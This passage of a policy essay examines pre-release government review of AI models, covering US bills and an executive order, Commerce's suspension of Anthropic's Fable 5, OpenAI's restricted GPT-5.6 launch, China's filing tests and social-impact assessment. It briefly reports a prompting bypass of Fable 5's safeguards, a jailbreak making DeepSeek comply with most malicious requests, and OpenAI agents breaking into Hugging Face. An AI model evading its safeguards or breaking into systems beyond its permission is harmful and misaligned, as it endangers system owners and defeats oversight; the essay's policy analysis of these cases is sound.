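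Senator Josh Hawley had proposed a tougher penalty a year earlier. His bill would put the Department of Energy in charge of compulsory testing, with fines of at least $1 million a day (Legisletter, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, 2025). A Senate draft of September 2026 came closer to giving the government a veto. Negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models, and would override state AI laws in exchange, according to a Reuters report relayed by Stan (*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). The talks had stalled by the end of the month (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

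A mandatory review reverses the burden of proof only if the law keeps a model off the market until it passes. Only *Certified Safe* plainly reverses the burden for release. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require disclosure. The EU's AI Act also requires developers to test models and reduce risk, but the Commission must justify stopping a model. Warner's July bill, Hawley's bill and Microsoft's plan would make government testing compulsory, which would give the government better evidence but would not require developers to prove their models safe. Under a power to block "unsafe" models, as in the Senate draft, the government would normally still have to show that a model is unsafe.

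### Capture and the protection of incumbents

A regulator is *captured* when it comes to serve the industry it supervises. AI Now saw this risk in the FDA's funding. Drug companies pay fees that cover the cost of reviews, so the agency has enough staff, but it must also account to those companies for its budget. Staff also move between the agency and the industry. AI has few specialists, so they are bound to move between regulators and developers too. Of the people who wrote or advised on *Trust but Verify*, one now works at Anthropic, one at OpenAI and one at the California office that receives developers' reports. None of this is improper, and a regulator that hired nobody with industry experience would be easy to fool.

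A legislature can take some fairly simple steps to limit companies' influence over the agency. It can fund the agency from taxes or from a levy that companies cannot negotiate, make officials wait before joining a firm they have regulated, and require the agency to publish the reasons for its decisions. Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies wanted Congress to let the states go beyond federal standards, which would give companies more than one regulator to win over. That would protect against a weak federal agency, but companies would have more rules to follow.

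Regulatory capture is also possible without an approval requirement. Companies that write their own safety frameworks and choose their own evaluators already control their oversight without having to influence a regulator. An imperfect regulator should therefore be compared with these present arrangements. A veto increases both the good a regulator can do and the harm it can do if captured. A captured agency that only collects reports does little harm, but one with a veto can officially certify a dangerous model, and customers may then stop asking about its safety.

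Established companies may benefit even from an honest regulator. Paperwork that costs $20 million adds 2% to the cost of a $1 billion model and 20% to the cost of a $100 million model. Officials also find it quicker to deal with firms they know. Carpenter argued in *Protection without Capture* (2004) that a regulator who is simply learning from experience can favour established firms without any corruption. Critics such as Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson think licensing would lead to "technological stagnation". The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were among those who supported licensing in 2023.

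Salvador considered this a shallow problem, because a high threshold exempts every company that cannot already afford an enormous training run. That answer works well for most start-ups but less well for a new company trying to reach the frontier, and it depends on keeping the threshold up to date. A state could help by paying for a new entrant's first review or by publishing standard tests that anyone can run. Developers of open-weight models would have a harder time than their rivals, since they cannot promise to fix a problem after release. Some of that disadvantage reflects a difference in risk, so a legislature should not try to remove it entirely.

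### Political misuse

The power to veto models also gives a government power over companies that influence what millions of people read. It could delay a critic's model, speed up approval of a supporter's, or signal that approval would be easier if the model gave friendlier answers about an election. Political views on safety can also change quickly. In September 2026, President Trump dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax" and then, on the 29th, signed a safety accord with the heads of AI companies, as Lau and colleagues recorded. An agency under close presidential control would have struggled to apply a consistent standard that month.

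Defenders of approval can reply that governments do not need a licensing law to pressure companies. The Trump administration held back American models in 2026 without one. A statute could make abuse harder by fixing the criteria in advance, setting deadlines, and giving a refused company written reasons and a quick appeal. Salvador's board, which includes independent experts, would make it harder for one official to act on a grudge.

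These protections are weakest where the burden of proof is on the developer and the standard is vague. An official who may refuse approval whenever doubt remains can nearly always justify a refusal, without the evidence that would be needed if the official had to prove danger. The more a law relies on the strong precautionary principle, the more it needs precise requirements, and so far nobody can write very precise ones for loss of control. A legislature could reduce the risk of unjustified refusals by limiting the veto to a short list of severe harms and keeping political content out of it altogether.

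### Whether a licence restrains speech

In the United States, a developer might argue that requiring a licence to release a model violates the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. American courts are particularly suspicious of *prior restraints*, rules that block speech before it occurs. Courts have not settled whether releasing a model is speech.

The nearest precedent concerns encryption. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, but federal rules required a licence to export it. A district court agreed that source code, the form in which programmers write and read software, is speech. An appeals panel also ruled for him in 1999, but did not extend its reasoning to object code, which normally only machines read. The appeals court later withdrew the panel's opinion, so the opinion is not binding.

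Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude from such cases that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. This is plausible, since people don't read a model's weights to learn what its developer thinks. They also expect courts to protect text that people use a model to produce, but not to protect the model itself as a speaker. They think a licensing system with proper procedural safeguards could survive even if a court treated release as speech. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours strict limits on AI development, and a developer's lawyer would very likely read the same cases differently.

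Those safeguards could conflict with a rule that developers must prove their models are safe. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to decide quickly, go to court themselves and prove that the law did not protect the film. If judges applied this to AI, the government would have to prove its case against each model, and the strong version of the precautionary principle would be unconstitutional in the United States, where most frontier developers are based. However, in *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court did not impose the same requirements on permits for park events, because the city did not judge what people planned to say.

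An AI licence would look more like the park permit if it depended on whether a model can break into computers or escape its developer's control, and more like film censorship if it required the model to avoid bias or misinformation, a requirement Salvador included. Pathogen-making instructions fall between the two, because they are words, but their danger lies in what people can do with them. Lawmakers who want a veto to survive in court therefore have another reason to confine it to dangerous capabilities.

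Congress would need to pass a new statute to require approval before release. Under the *major questions doctrine*, courts expect clear permission from Congress before an agency claims a power of great economic or political importance, and Mark and Scher doubt that existing laws give it. They think administrative procedure is a bigger obstacle to an approval requirement than the First Amendment is, because an agency must consult the public and defend each rule in court, and developers may replace the models a rule covers before the agency finishes writing it.

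## Pre-release review in practice in the United States and China

China and the United States have both held finished models back from the public. Since 2023, the Chinese government has reviewed generative AI services under published rules before they launch. The US government began restricting models in June 2026 under an old export-control law, within days of an executive order that disclaimed any licensing requirement.

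### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave its aims as stronger cybersecurity, protection for critical infrastructure and continued American leadership in AI. The order's text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up the classified test of cyber abilities and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency would use the test to decide which systems are "covered frontier models". Under the framework, developers could ask whether a model is covered, let the government examine it, and help choose the "trusted partners" that would get it early.

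Under the order, the examination of up to 30 days comes before release to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, though press accounts often describe it as coming before public release. If those partners then had the model for three weeks before the public, the public could get it 51 days after the government did. Not all of that time would be delay, since the developer might be testing the model anyway.

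Under Section 3(c), the order cannot be read to authorize a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Another clause states that the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer that volunteered a model could not sue to get an answer on time. The president had withdrawn a more ambitious draft, according to the Hoover Institution. In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Congressional Research Service noted that a major developer might decline to take part, the criteria might cover too few models, or 30 days might be too short to find the danger.

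Early critics disagreed about what was wrong with the order. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thought the order provided the basis for a workable system but should have made that system mandatory. Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, objected that the order relied on broad executive discretion and bypassed ordinary rulemaking. Heath's concern soon became more pressing than Olaizola Rosenblat's, because the government used its discretion before the framework existed.

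### The withdrawal and return of Anthropic's models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to members of Project Glasswing, the company's programme for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers worked with the company before launch and together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's defences without finding a universal jailbreak.

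On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, barring it from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence, including those in the United States and on its own staff. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave no reason for the restriction, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

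The reason, which emerged later, was that researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that this was routine defensive work. Its report *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) recounts that the company gave the same tasks to weaker models, including competitors'. Many found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models tested on the exploit could reproduce it, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

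If Anthropic is right, the order did little to reduce the risk from this technique, because attackers could get the same help elsewhere. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and the government has not published its own analysis. Officials might have feared that a narrow bypass was the first sign of a wider one, which was a reasonable worry about a model that had been on sale for three days. That worry would justify a short pause better than a rule based on nationality, since an American criminal could use the same prompt.

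The models came back in two steps:

- On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to go to a list of named organisations. He had considered the risk that someone would divert the model to other users and was satisfied with the safeguards, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).
- On 30 June, he withdrew the licence requirement for both models in a letter quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned to users the next day.

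In between, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. It also flagged a larger number of harmless coding and debugging requests, which Anthropic passed to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That finding is slightly awkward for the government because it suggests the safeguards were already good when Commerce stopped the model.

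Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, quicker warnings about jailbreaks, computing power for joint research, and help with a voluntary industry standard. It proposed scoring each jailbreak by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. The Amazon technique would presumably have scored low on the first criterion. Lutnick said publicly that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026). He may have meant only its security, but "alignment" could cover much more.

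Much of the harm fell on customers, who lost the model without notice for 19 days and got back a version that refused more often. Anthropic's other models stayed available, which limited the loss for most users. The loss may have been more serious for people defending computer systems. Project Glasswing had about 200 member firms, including Apple, Cisco and Microsoft, according to Fortune (2026). Axios reported that the withdrawal had also weakened the cyber capabilities of American allies. The order came weeks after Anthropic filed confidentially to sell shares to the public.

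### Whether access is an export

The order's legal basis was doubtful. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The department's lawyers had to treat a conversation with Fable 5 as an export of Fable 5. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why that interpretation is strained. Showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export if it "releases" the technology, but a person who types a question into a chatbot never sees the weights or source code. Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

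Commerce also cited a regulation about military intelligence in a few countries, including Russia and China, to justify restricting foreigners from all countries. The government's best argument is probably distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains a rival on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of this. But the export rules' provision on showing technology to foreigners excludes machine-readable software, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it with a lot of effort. By analogy, a conversation with a model would not count as an export just because someone could copy the model through its answers.

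Members of Congress wrote to Lutnick on 18 June. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), said the order appeared to be a significant new application of export-control powers, with implications well beyond one model. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, a week before Commerce withdrew the requirement.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

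OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to the public on 26 June. At the government's request, it instead gave the model to about 20 companies whose participation the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI said only that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. The stated concern was cybersecurity. Holmberg's *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (2026) reports that officials cleared a wider launch after technical testing and talks with OpenAI's executives. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July.

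OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* gives some idea of what the government was reviewing. The model could find bugs in the software underlying Chrome and Firefox, as well as some of the building blocks of an attack, but it did not produce a complete working attack on its own in the company's tests. OpenAI therefore judged that the model had not reached its "Critical" threshold for cyber risk. The company released the model in phases partly because such thresholds cannot capture every way people might use a model. The developer itself was making a precautionary argument, although it had evidently wanted to launch more widely.

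| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| What the government used | A licence requirement backed by penalties | A request |
| What happened | Anthropic withdrew both models three days after release | OpenAI launched to about 20 companies instead of the public |
| Reason | A reported way around Fable 5's safeguards | Possible cybersecurity risks |
| Known steps before wider release | A new classifier, government tests and promises of cooperation | Further tests and talks |
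| Time the public waited | 19 days | 13 days |

OpenAI probably suffered less than Anthropic because it did not have to recall anything. The arrangement mainly harmed everyone outside the chosen group, including small security firms that might have used the model to protect their customers. The chosen companies got a head start of nearly two weeks. OpenAI accepted the arrangement as the quickest route to a broad launch but said it should not become the "long-term default".

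### Why critics call this licensing

OpenAI described its own case as voluntary, and legally it was, but it agreed to the request two weeks after the government stopped a competitor's product. In July, members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee asked Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control bureau, how the government could make the next company come forward. He replied that companies now know the government has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models", as S&P Global (2026) reported. A company that hears this from the official who controls those tools will not feel entirely free to refuse.

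The think tanks that object to the arrangement have little else in common. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that no single step amounted to licensing, but that together the steps let the president decide what standard a model must meet, who gets it first and when the public may have it. Adam Conner, its author, gave the example of an administration that makes the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election, but not the Democratic National Committee. Nothing suggests that this has happened, but under secret rules, nobody outside could find out if it did.

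The Cato Institute, which opposes an FDA for AI, concluded that the informal system was worse than a formal one in some respects. When the FDA rejects a drug, the company gets technical reasons tied to a specific risk and can contest them, whereas Anthropic got a letter without reasons and had to negotiate in private. Cato's strongest point is that no one outside the government knows what made these models too dangerous to release or what later made them safe enough, so other developers cannot prepare their models to pass review.

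Critics also fear retaliation, and the fear has some basis. The Pentagon had earlier designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after a contract dispute. In August, a federal judge ruled the government's actions in that dispute "illegal and baseless", according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026). The ruling did not concern the export order and does not show that Commerce acted out of spite. But it is now harder to ask companies to trust the administration's good faith when officials give no reasons.

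The administration argues that it must be able to act quickly on dangers it cannot discuss in public. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House. He denied that the order followed from a phone call and testified that it rested on the government's own assessment of the risk of spreading the model. He explained that an "is informed" letter does not need the review by other departments that an ordinary licence application gets. When a Republican member asked about making rules in advance, Kessler doubted that more regulation "equates to more national security", although he expected the government to write more rules for frontier releases.

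Some of this is persuasive, but it justifies secrecy for only a few weeks. Publishing the details of an unrepaired jailbreak would help attackers, and an agency required to hold a public consultation first could not have stopped a dangerous model in three days. By 1 July, however, Anthropic had itself described the technique in general terms and blocked it, and the government could then have published a summary of its reasons without much risk. Conner accepted that the order may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Conner wanted Congress to allow temporary restrictions of this kind, with compulsory disclosure, court review and a possible congressional override.

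### The unpublished framework

The voluntary framework was not due until 1 August, so it played no formal part in either June case. The administration announced that it was ready on time but did not publish it. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued four federal bodies on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes the group's complaint that the government had also not disclosed which companies take part or the framework's legal basis. In court, the group called the system a "secret de facto regulatory regime", according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*.

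In September, the two sides narrowed the request to four items:

- the framework itself
- the terms on which companies join GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for information about software vulnerabilities
- the names of the trusted partners
- the legal authority for the framework and the clearinghouse.

The government replied by letter on 30 October that it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and was withholding all of them in full. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index that came with the letter, which lists a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The government withheld that document under exemptions for classified information, secrets protected by other laws and internal deliberations. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI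 Testing Framework* noted that the refusal came despite the agreement in September.

The test questions may have to stay secret, but it is hard to see why the rest of the framework should, including the legal authority and the deadlines. Banks know the rules that examiners apply, but not which loans the examiners will check. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, Conner (2026) listed open questions including which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing them with foreign governments. The second question matters to Britain, whose AI Security Institute relies on voluntary access to American models. Allen described the framework as covering models whose developers do not release their code. If that exempts open-weight models, the government reviews releases that a company can reverse but not those it cannot, which is close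 to the opposite of what a precautionary rule would do.

### The September accord

On 29 September, President Trump met the heads of AI companies at the White House and announced a safety agreement. News reports give it two names. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, describe "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", which Trump published that day; "super intelligence" is his preferred term for AI in general. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". These are almost certainly the same document, because they have the same date and the same six signatories: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI.

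Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) summarises the companies' commitments as controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. The companies promise to monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended, and to give the responsible staff enough power to stop models from breaking into computer systems. Outside assessors check the controls, and an independent board committee reads the reports.

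This covers internal use as well as release, which the June order did not clearly do. An outside audit might also have caught a gap like the one in Anthropic's filters. However, the accord lets the companies decide what level of risk is acceptable and whether a bad audit should delay a launch. The announcement included no means of enforcement, and Trump called the agreement "morally binding".

In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) welcomed the commitment as a path towards a standard for self-regulation but noted that it leaves other questions open. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called it a start. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A promise to empower oversight staff is meant to address this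 problem, but a company under pressure to launch can easily break it.

### China's filing system

China's review is older, more routine and much better documented than that of the United States. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August 2023. They require a company to carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) if its service can influence public opinion or mobilise people. Officials have applied this requirement to most chatbots open to the public. Companies that only develop AI or use it internally are exempt.

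Formally, this is a filing and not a licence, but in practice a company waits for its filing number before it launches. It first submits documents to the provincial office of the CAC, normally including its own security assessment, its terms of service, its instructions to the people who labelled its training data, a list of blocked keywords and a bank of test questions. Officials also put questions to the model themselves. If the provincial office is satisfied, the application goes to the national body in Beijing.

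The tests follow a technical document of February 2024, TC260-003, which a national standard on similar lines replaced in November 2025. The 2024 document lists 31 risks in five groups: violations of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, infringement of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medical advice. The company must then meet numerical targets:

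| What the company checks | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

The last row is a sensible addition because a model could otherwise pass by refusing every question. It includes questions about China's political system and history, so a company can't pass by blocking the whole subject.

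By the CAC's count, 302 services had completed the filing by the end of 2024 and 748 by the end of 2025, an average increase of about 37 a month. Another 435 applications had completed a simpler registration for products built on a model that has already passed. The CAC publishes the services that succeed but not those that fail or withdraw, so outsiders cannot calculate a pass rate. Many of the 748 are small, specialised services, so the figure is not a count of frontier models.

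There are no official figures for how long the process takes, and the Interim Measures set no deadline. The separate rules on filing algorithms give officials 30 working days once the papers are complete, but preparing and correcting the papers can take longer. Chinese advisers commonly tell clients to allow three to six months. An employee of a company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times in 2024 that its model had failed the first time for unclear reasons, and that the whole process had taken months. The largest companies may get through fastest. Baidu opened its Ernie Bot to everyone on 31 August 2023, two weeks after the rules took effect, though it had been showing the product to officials and selected users since March.

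Much of this is control of speech. Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu found in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026) that Chinese models refused questions about Chinese politics much more often than American models did. A service can fail review for discussing a forbidden subject accurately, which has nothing to do with safety as the term is used elsewhere in this debate. Other requirements, on privacy, discrimination and reliable medical answers, would fit in a European law. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang has argued that Chinese regulation looks strict but has been fairly lenient towards AI companies in practice, because the government also wants the industry to grow. The steady rise in filings is consistent with her argument.

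The most serious dangers get little attention. The 2024 document told companies to watch for models that might deceive people, copy themselves or help to make malicious software and biological weapons, but it set no test for any of these. The numerical targets would be of little use for them. A model that refuses 95% of forbidden requests still lets through one in 20. That may be tolerable when the request is for a rude joke about a politician, but it is too many when a persistent attacker could keep asking until the model explains how to make a pathogen.

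CAISI provided some evidence of the gap in September 2025, when it tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose chatbot had completed the filing. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. CAISI is part of a government that competes with China, and it tested the published weights without the filters on DeepSeek's own service. But anyone can download those weights, and China's filing requirement applies to offering a service, so a company can pass the review and still publish a model with weak defences.

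### How far the reviews test precaution

These cases are fairly good evidence that a government can require review before release without halting releases, but they are a poor guide to how long a demanding safety review would take. The American delays ended when a few officials and executives reached agreement, and the Chinese timings mostly reflect paperwork and tests of content. A regulator that required companies to show that their models could not help an amateur make a virus would need different tests, and perhaps much longer ones.

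It is also unknown how much harm the reviews prevented. Fable 5 was on sale for three days with its original safeguards, and Anthropic reported no harmful use of the Amazon technique. The government may have acted in time, or there may have been nothing to prevent. Determining which would require knowing what attackers tried to do with comparable models that stayed on sale during the same weeks.

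The American order came closest to the strong precautionary principle. Once Commerce had imposed the licence requirement, the models stayed offline until Anthropic satisfied it, which in practice moved the burden of proof to the company. But Commerce never announced what Anthropic had to prove. Its approval might mean that the new classifier met a demanding standard, that the original fear was exaggerated, or that the government valued Anthropic's promises of cooperation more than the restriction. Chinese companies, by contrast, know what standard they must meet, but it mainly concerns whether content is acceptable.

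Neither government has therefore tried the rule that advocates of precaution usually propose, which is that a developer must meet a published safety standard before release. Outsiders could learn more from the next American review if the government then disclosed the level of risk it would accept, a summary of the test results, and the reasons for its decision. It could do this without publishing the test questions.

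## Social-impact assessment of a general-purpose model

American officials held back Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 because they were worried about cyberattacks. They gave no sign of asking who would lose work because of the models, whether the public wanted them, or whether a different product would have met the same need. A social-impact assessment covers these questions, along with a project's effects on rights, institutions and the environment. Governments already require similar studies for modified crops, railways and software that helps decide welfare claims. Frontier models are harder to assess because their developers don't know what most customers will do with them.

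### From scope to monitoring

When a company wants to sell a new general-purpose model as a service and the model has passed every safety test, the assessor starts by choosing which effects to study, called the *scope*. The scope can be wide, as in the Norwegian Government's regulations on genetically modified organisms. Applicants discuss whether anyone needs the product, whether it is significantly better than similar products already on sale, how it will affect employment in rural areas and in other countries, and whether it fits the population's moral views. They can leave out questions irrelevant to their case.

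AI has too many possible effects for an assessor to cover them all. *Beyond Risk* (Fourie, 2025) cites a study by Vinuesa and colleagues, which found that AI could help achieve 134 of the 169 targets in the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals and hinder 59, so at least 24 targets are in both groups. A more practical scope would be the uses that the company advertises, those already common with its earlier models, and a few serious effects that critics can describe in some detail.

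The next step is to set the *baseline*, an account of what would happen without the new model. As when estimating what is lost by holding a model back, the right comparison is with the best model already on sale, not with a world without AI. The new model's added effect may be small even when AI as a whole is changing society greatly.

The assessor then *forecasts* each effect and says who would gain and who would lose. Safety tests help little with this. Fourie cites Griffin and Jacobs's analysis of about 100 AI safety evaluations, which found that no single evaluation can reliably measure a system's social impact. With misinformation, a tester can measure how often a model's answers are false, but the harm depends on whether the answers change people's opinions and what people do as a result.

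*Consultation* lets the people affected challenge the forecast while the company can still change its plans. The assessor also compares *alternatives*, such as offering the model to hospitals before call centres, forbidding certain uses, waiting six months, or not releasing the model at all. The last option belongs in the study only if somebody has the power to choose it, because otherwise the company will include it only to dismiss it.

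Someone then has to make the *decision*, and *monitoring* afterwards shows whether the forecast was right. The Norwegian regulations require a monitoring plan and limit a product's first approval to ten years. But the plan covers only health and the environment, not jobs or ethics, so officials could approve a crop partly for its social benefits and never find out whether those benefits appeared. A law on AI models could avoid this by requiring the company to specify, before release, which results would reopen the decision. For an open-weight model, monitoring can only improve the next decision, because released weights can't be recalled.

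### Whether a bad finding can stop the project

Four existing laws require assessments that are broader than a safety test or different from one. The laws differ most in what happens when an assessment finds problems.

| Law | Who assesses what | Can a bad finding stop the project? |
|---|---|---|
| Norway's Gene Technology Act | An applicant who wants to release a genetically modified organism | Yes. The government can refuse on ethics, social benefit or sustainability alone |
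| US National Environmental Policy Act | A federal agency, for major projects that it carries out, funds or permits | No, though a court can set an approval aside if the study was inadequate |
| Article 27 of the EU's AI Act | Public bodies and some private ones, before they first use a high-risk AI system | No. They report the results to an authority, but the article gives it no power to refuse |
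| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | A federal department, before software makes or supports decisions about people | Not by itself. A high score brings stricter safeguards and may require senior approval |

The US National Environmental Policy Act dates from 1970 and is the model for environmental assessment in much of the world. An agency must describe a project's significant environmental effects and compare the project with reasonable alternatives, including no action. Since 2023, it must also consider any environmental harm from not going ahead. The Act then allows the agency to approve even the most damaging option if it has studied the damage. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the Supreme Court explained that the Act "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action."

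The Act still has some force, because opponents can sue over gaps in a study and a company may change its plans to avoid a lawsuit. But courts have narrowed what an agency must study in two ways that matter for AI. In 1983, the Supreme Court held that the Act did not cover residents' psychological distress at the restart of a reactor at Three Mile Island, because the distress came from fear of an accident, not from a change in the physical environment. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) concerned a planned 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah. The Court held that the agency did not have to assess the effects of extra drilling at one end of the line or refining at the other, because those were separate projects.

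A general-purpose model resembles that railway in that most of its social effects come from what other businesses do with it. A legislature that copied the American law as courts now read it could get a thorough study of a developer's data centres and nothing on the jobs cut by the developer's customers. The legislature would also need to attach the study to a federal decision, such as a licence, because no agency has a decision to make when a company releases a model on its own authority.

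Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires an impact assessment from the *deployer*, the organisation that uses a high-risk system, if it is a public body, provides public services, or uses AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. The deployer describes how and for how long it will use the system, which groups it is likely to affect, the specific risks to them, how people will oversee it, and what will happen if something goes wrong. This is much easier than assessing a general-purpose model, since a bank that scores loan applications knows who its applicants are. But the article doesn't require the company that built the underlying model to do an assessment, or anyone to add up the effects of many separate deployments.

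Britain's Joint Committee on Human Rights objected to this kind of arrangement in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). It found that developers are far too free to pass liability on to deployers, who are often less powerful and badly placed to identify risks. The committee wanted whoever is best able to prevent the harm to be responsible for it. That will sometimes be the developer and sometimes the bank, so a sensible law would probably make the developer give its customers the information they need for their own assessments.

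Article 27 has not yet taken effect. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, published in July 2026, postponed the rules for this class of high-risk system from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (Future of Privacy Forum, *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*). European digital rights organisations fear that the delay will leave permanent gaps. Their joint analysis, EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), points out that systems already on the market by then may escape the high-risk rules unless they are substantially modified, and that public authorities have until August 2030 to comply. Deployers may also refer to an existing data-protection assessment instead of repeating it. EDRi accepts this where the two assessments overlap, but many organisations treat data protection as a matter of security, so their assessments may miss discrimination by a system that leaks no data.

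Canada's directive comes closest to a scoring system. Before a federal department uses software to make or support a decision about someone, it answers about 100 questions on the system, the decision and the data. The answers produce a percentage score, which places the system at one of four levels. If the department has taken enough precautions, the score is reduced by 15%. A system that scored 55% would be at Level III, where the department's most senior official must approve it and a person must make the final decision. With enough precautions, its score would drop to about 47%, which is Level II, and neither requirement would apply. At Level IV, the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, must approve the system.

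The score makes the process quick and consistent, and departments must publish the results. Scoring works because the questions concern a single decision, such as whether to grant a permit. For a general-purpose model, the answer to "How long will the effects on the individual last?" would differ for each user. Departments also score themselves, so a department near a scoring boundary has a reason to be lenient.

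### Norway's broad tests after 33 years

Norway has the longest experience with a law that lets officials refuse a product even if it is safe. The *Gene Technology Act* (1993), administered by the Ministry of Climate and Environment, allows the government to approve the release of a genetically modified organism only if there is no risk to health or the environment. The government must also give "considerable weight" to whether the release will benefit society and promote sustainable development. The Act's purpose clause says the use of such organisms must also be ethically justifiable.

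Norway has once treated an ethical objection as sufficient reason to ban a product. Maize line 1507 resists certain insects and tolerates a weedkiller called glufosinate ammonium. The EU had approved it for animal feed and industrial use, which made it legal in Norway unless the government prohibited it. Norway's Environment Agency concluded that it was as safe as other maize and advised against a ban, but the government banned it by royal decree in June 2017. The ministry accepted that the maize posed no added risk in Norway. It objected that farmers abroad would grow the crop with glufosinate ammonium, which Norway had taken off its own market in 2008, and it considered this ethical problem sufficient by itself.

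By the same reasoning, a regulator might refuse to approve a frontier model because its developer had paid foreign workers very little to label violent images for the training data, even if the finished model endangered nobody. No safety test would detect how those workers were treated, but many people would consider it relevant to the decision.

The ministry had to show that Norwegians held the moral view it relied on. It cited surveys, including one from 2017 that found considerable scepticism about biotechnology in food, and the responses to public consultations. Most of the organisations that responded wanted a ban, including the trade union confederation, farmers' groups and conservationists, while several universities and scientific bodies were more favourable. The ministry also knew of nobody in Norway who wanted to buy the living maize, so refusing it had little downside. A government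 that refused a popular AI model on moral grounds would have to explain why those grounds outweighed the wishes of millions of people who wanted to use it.

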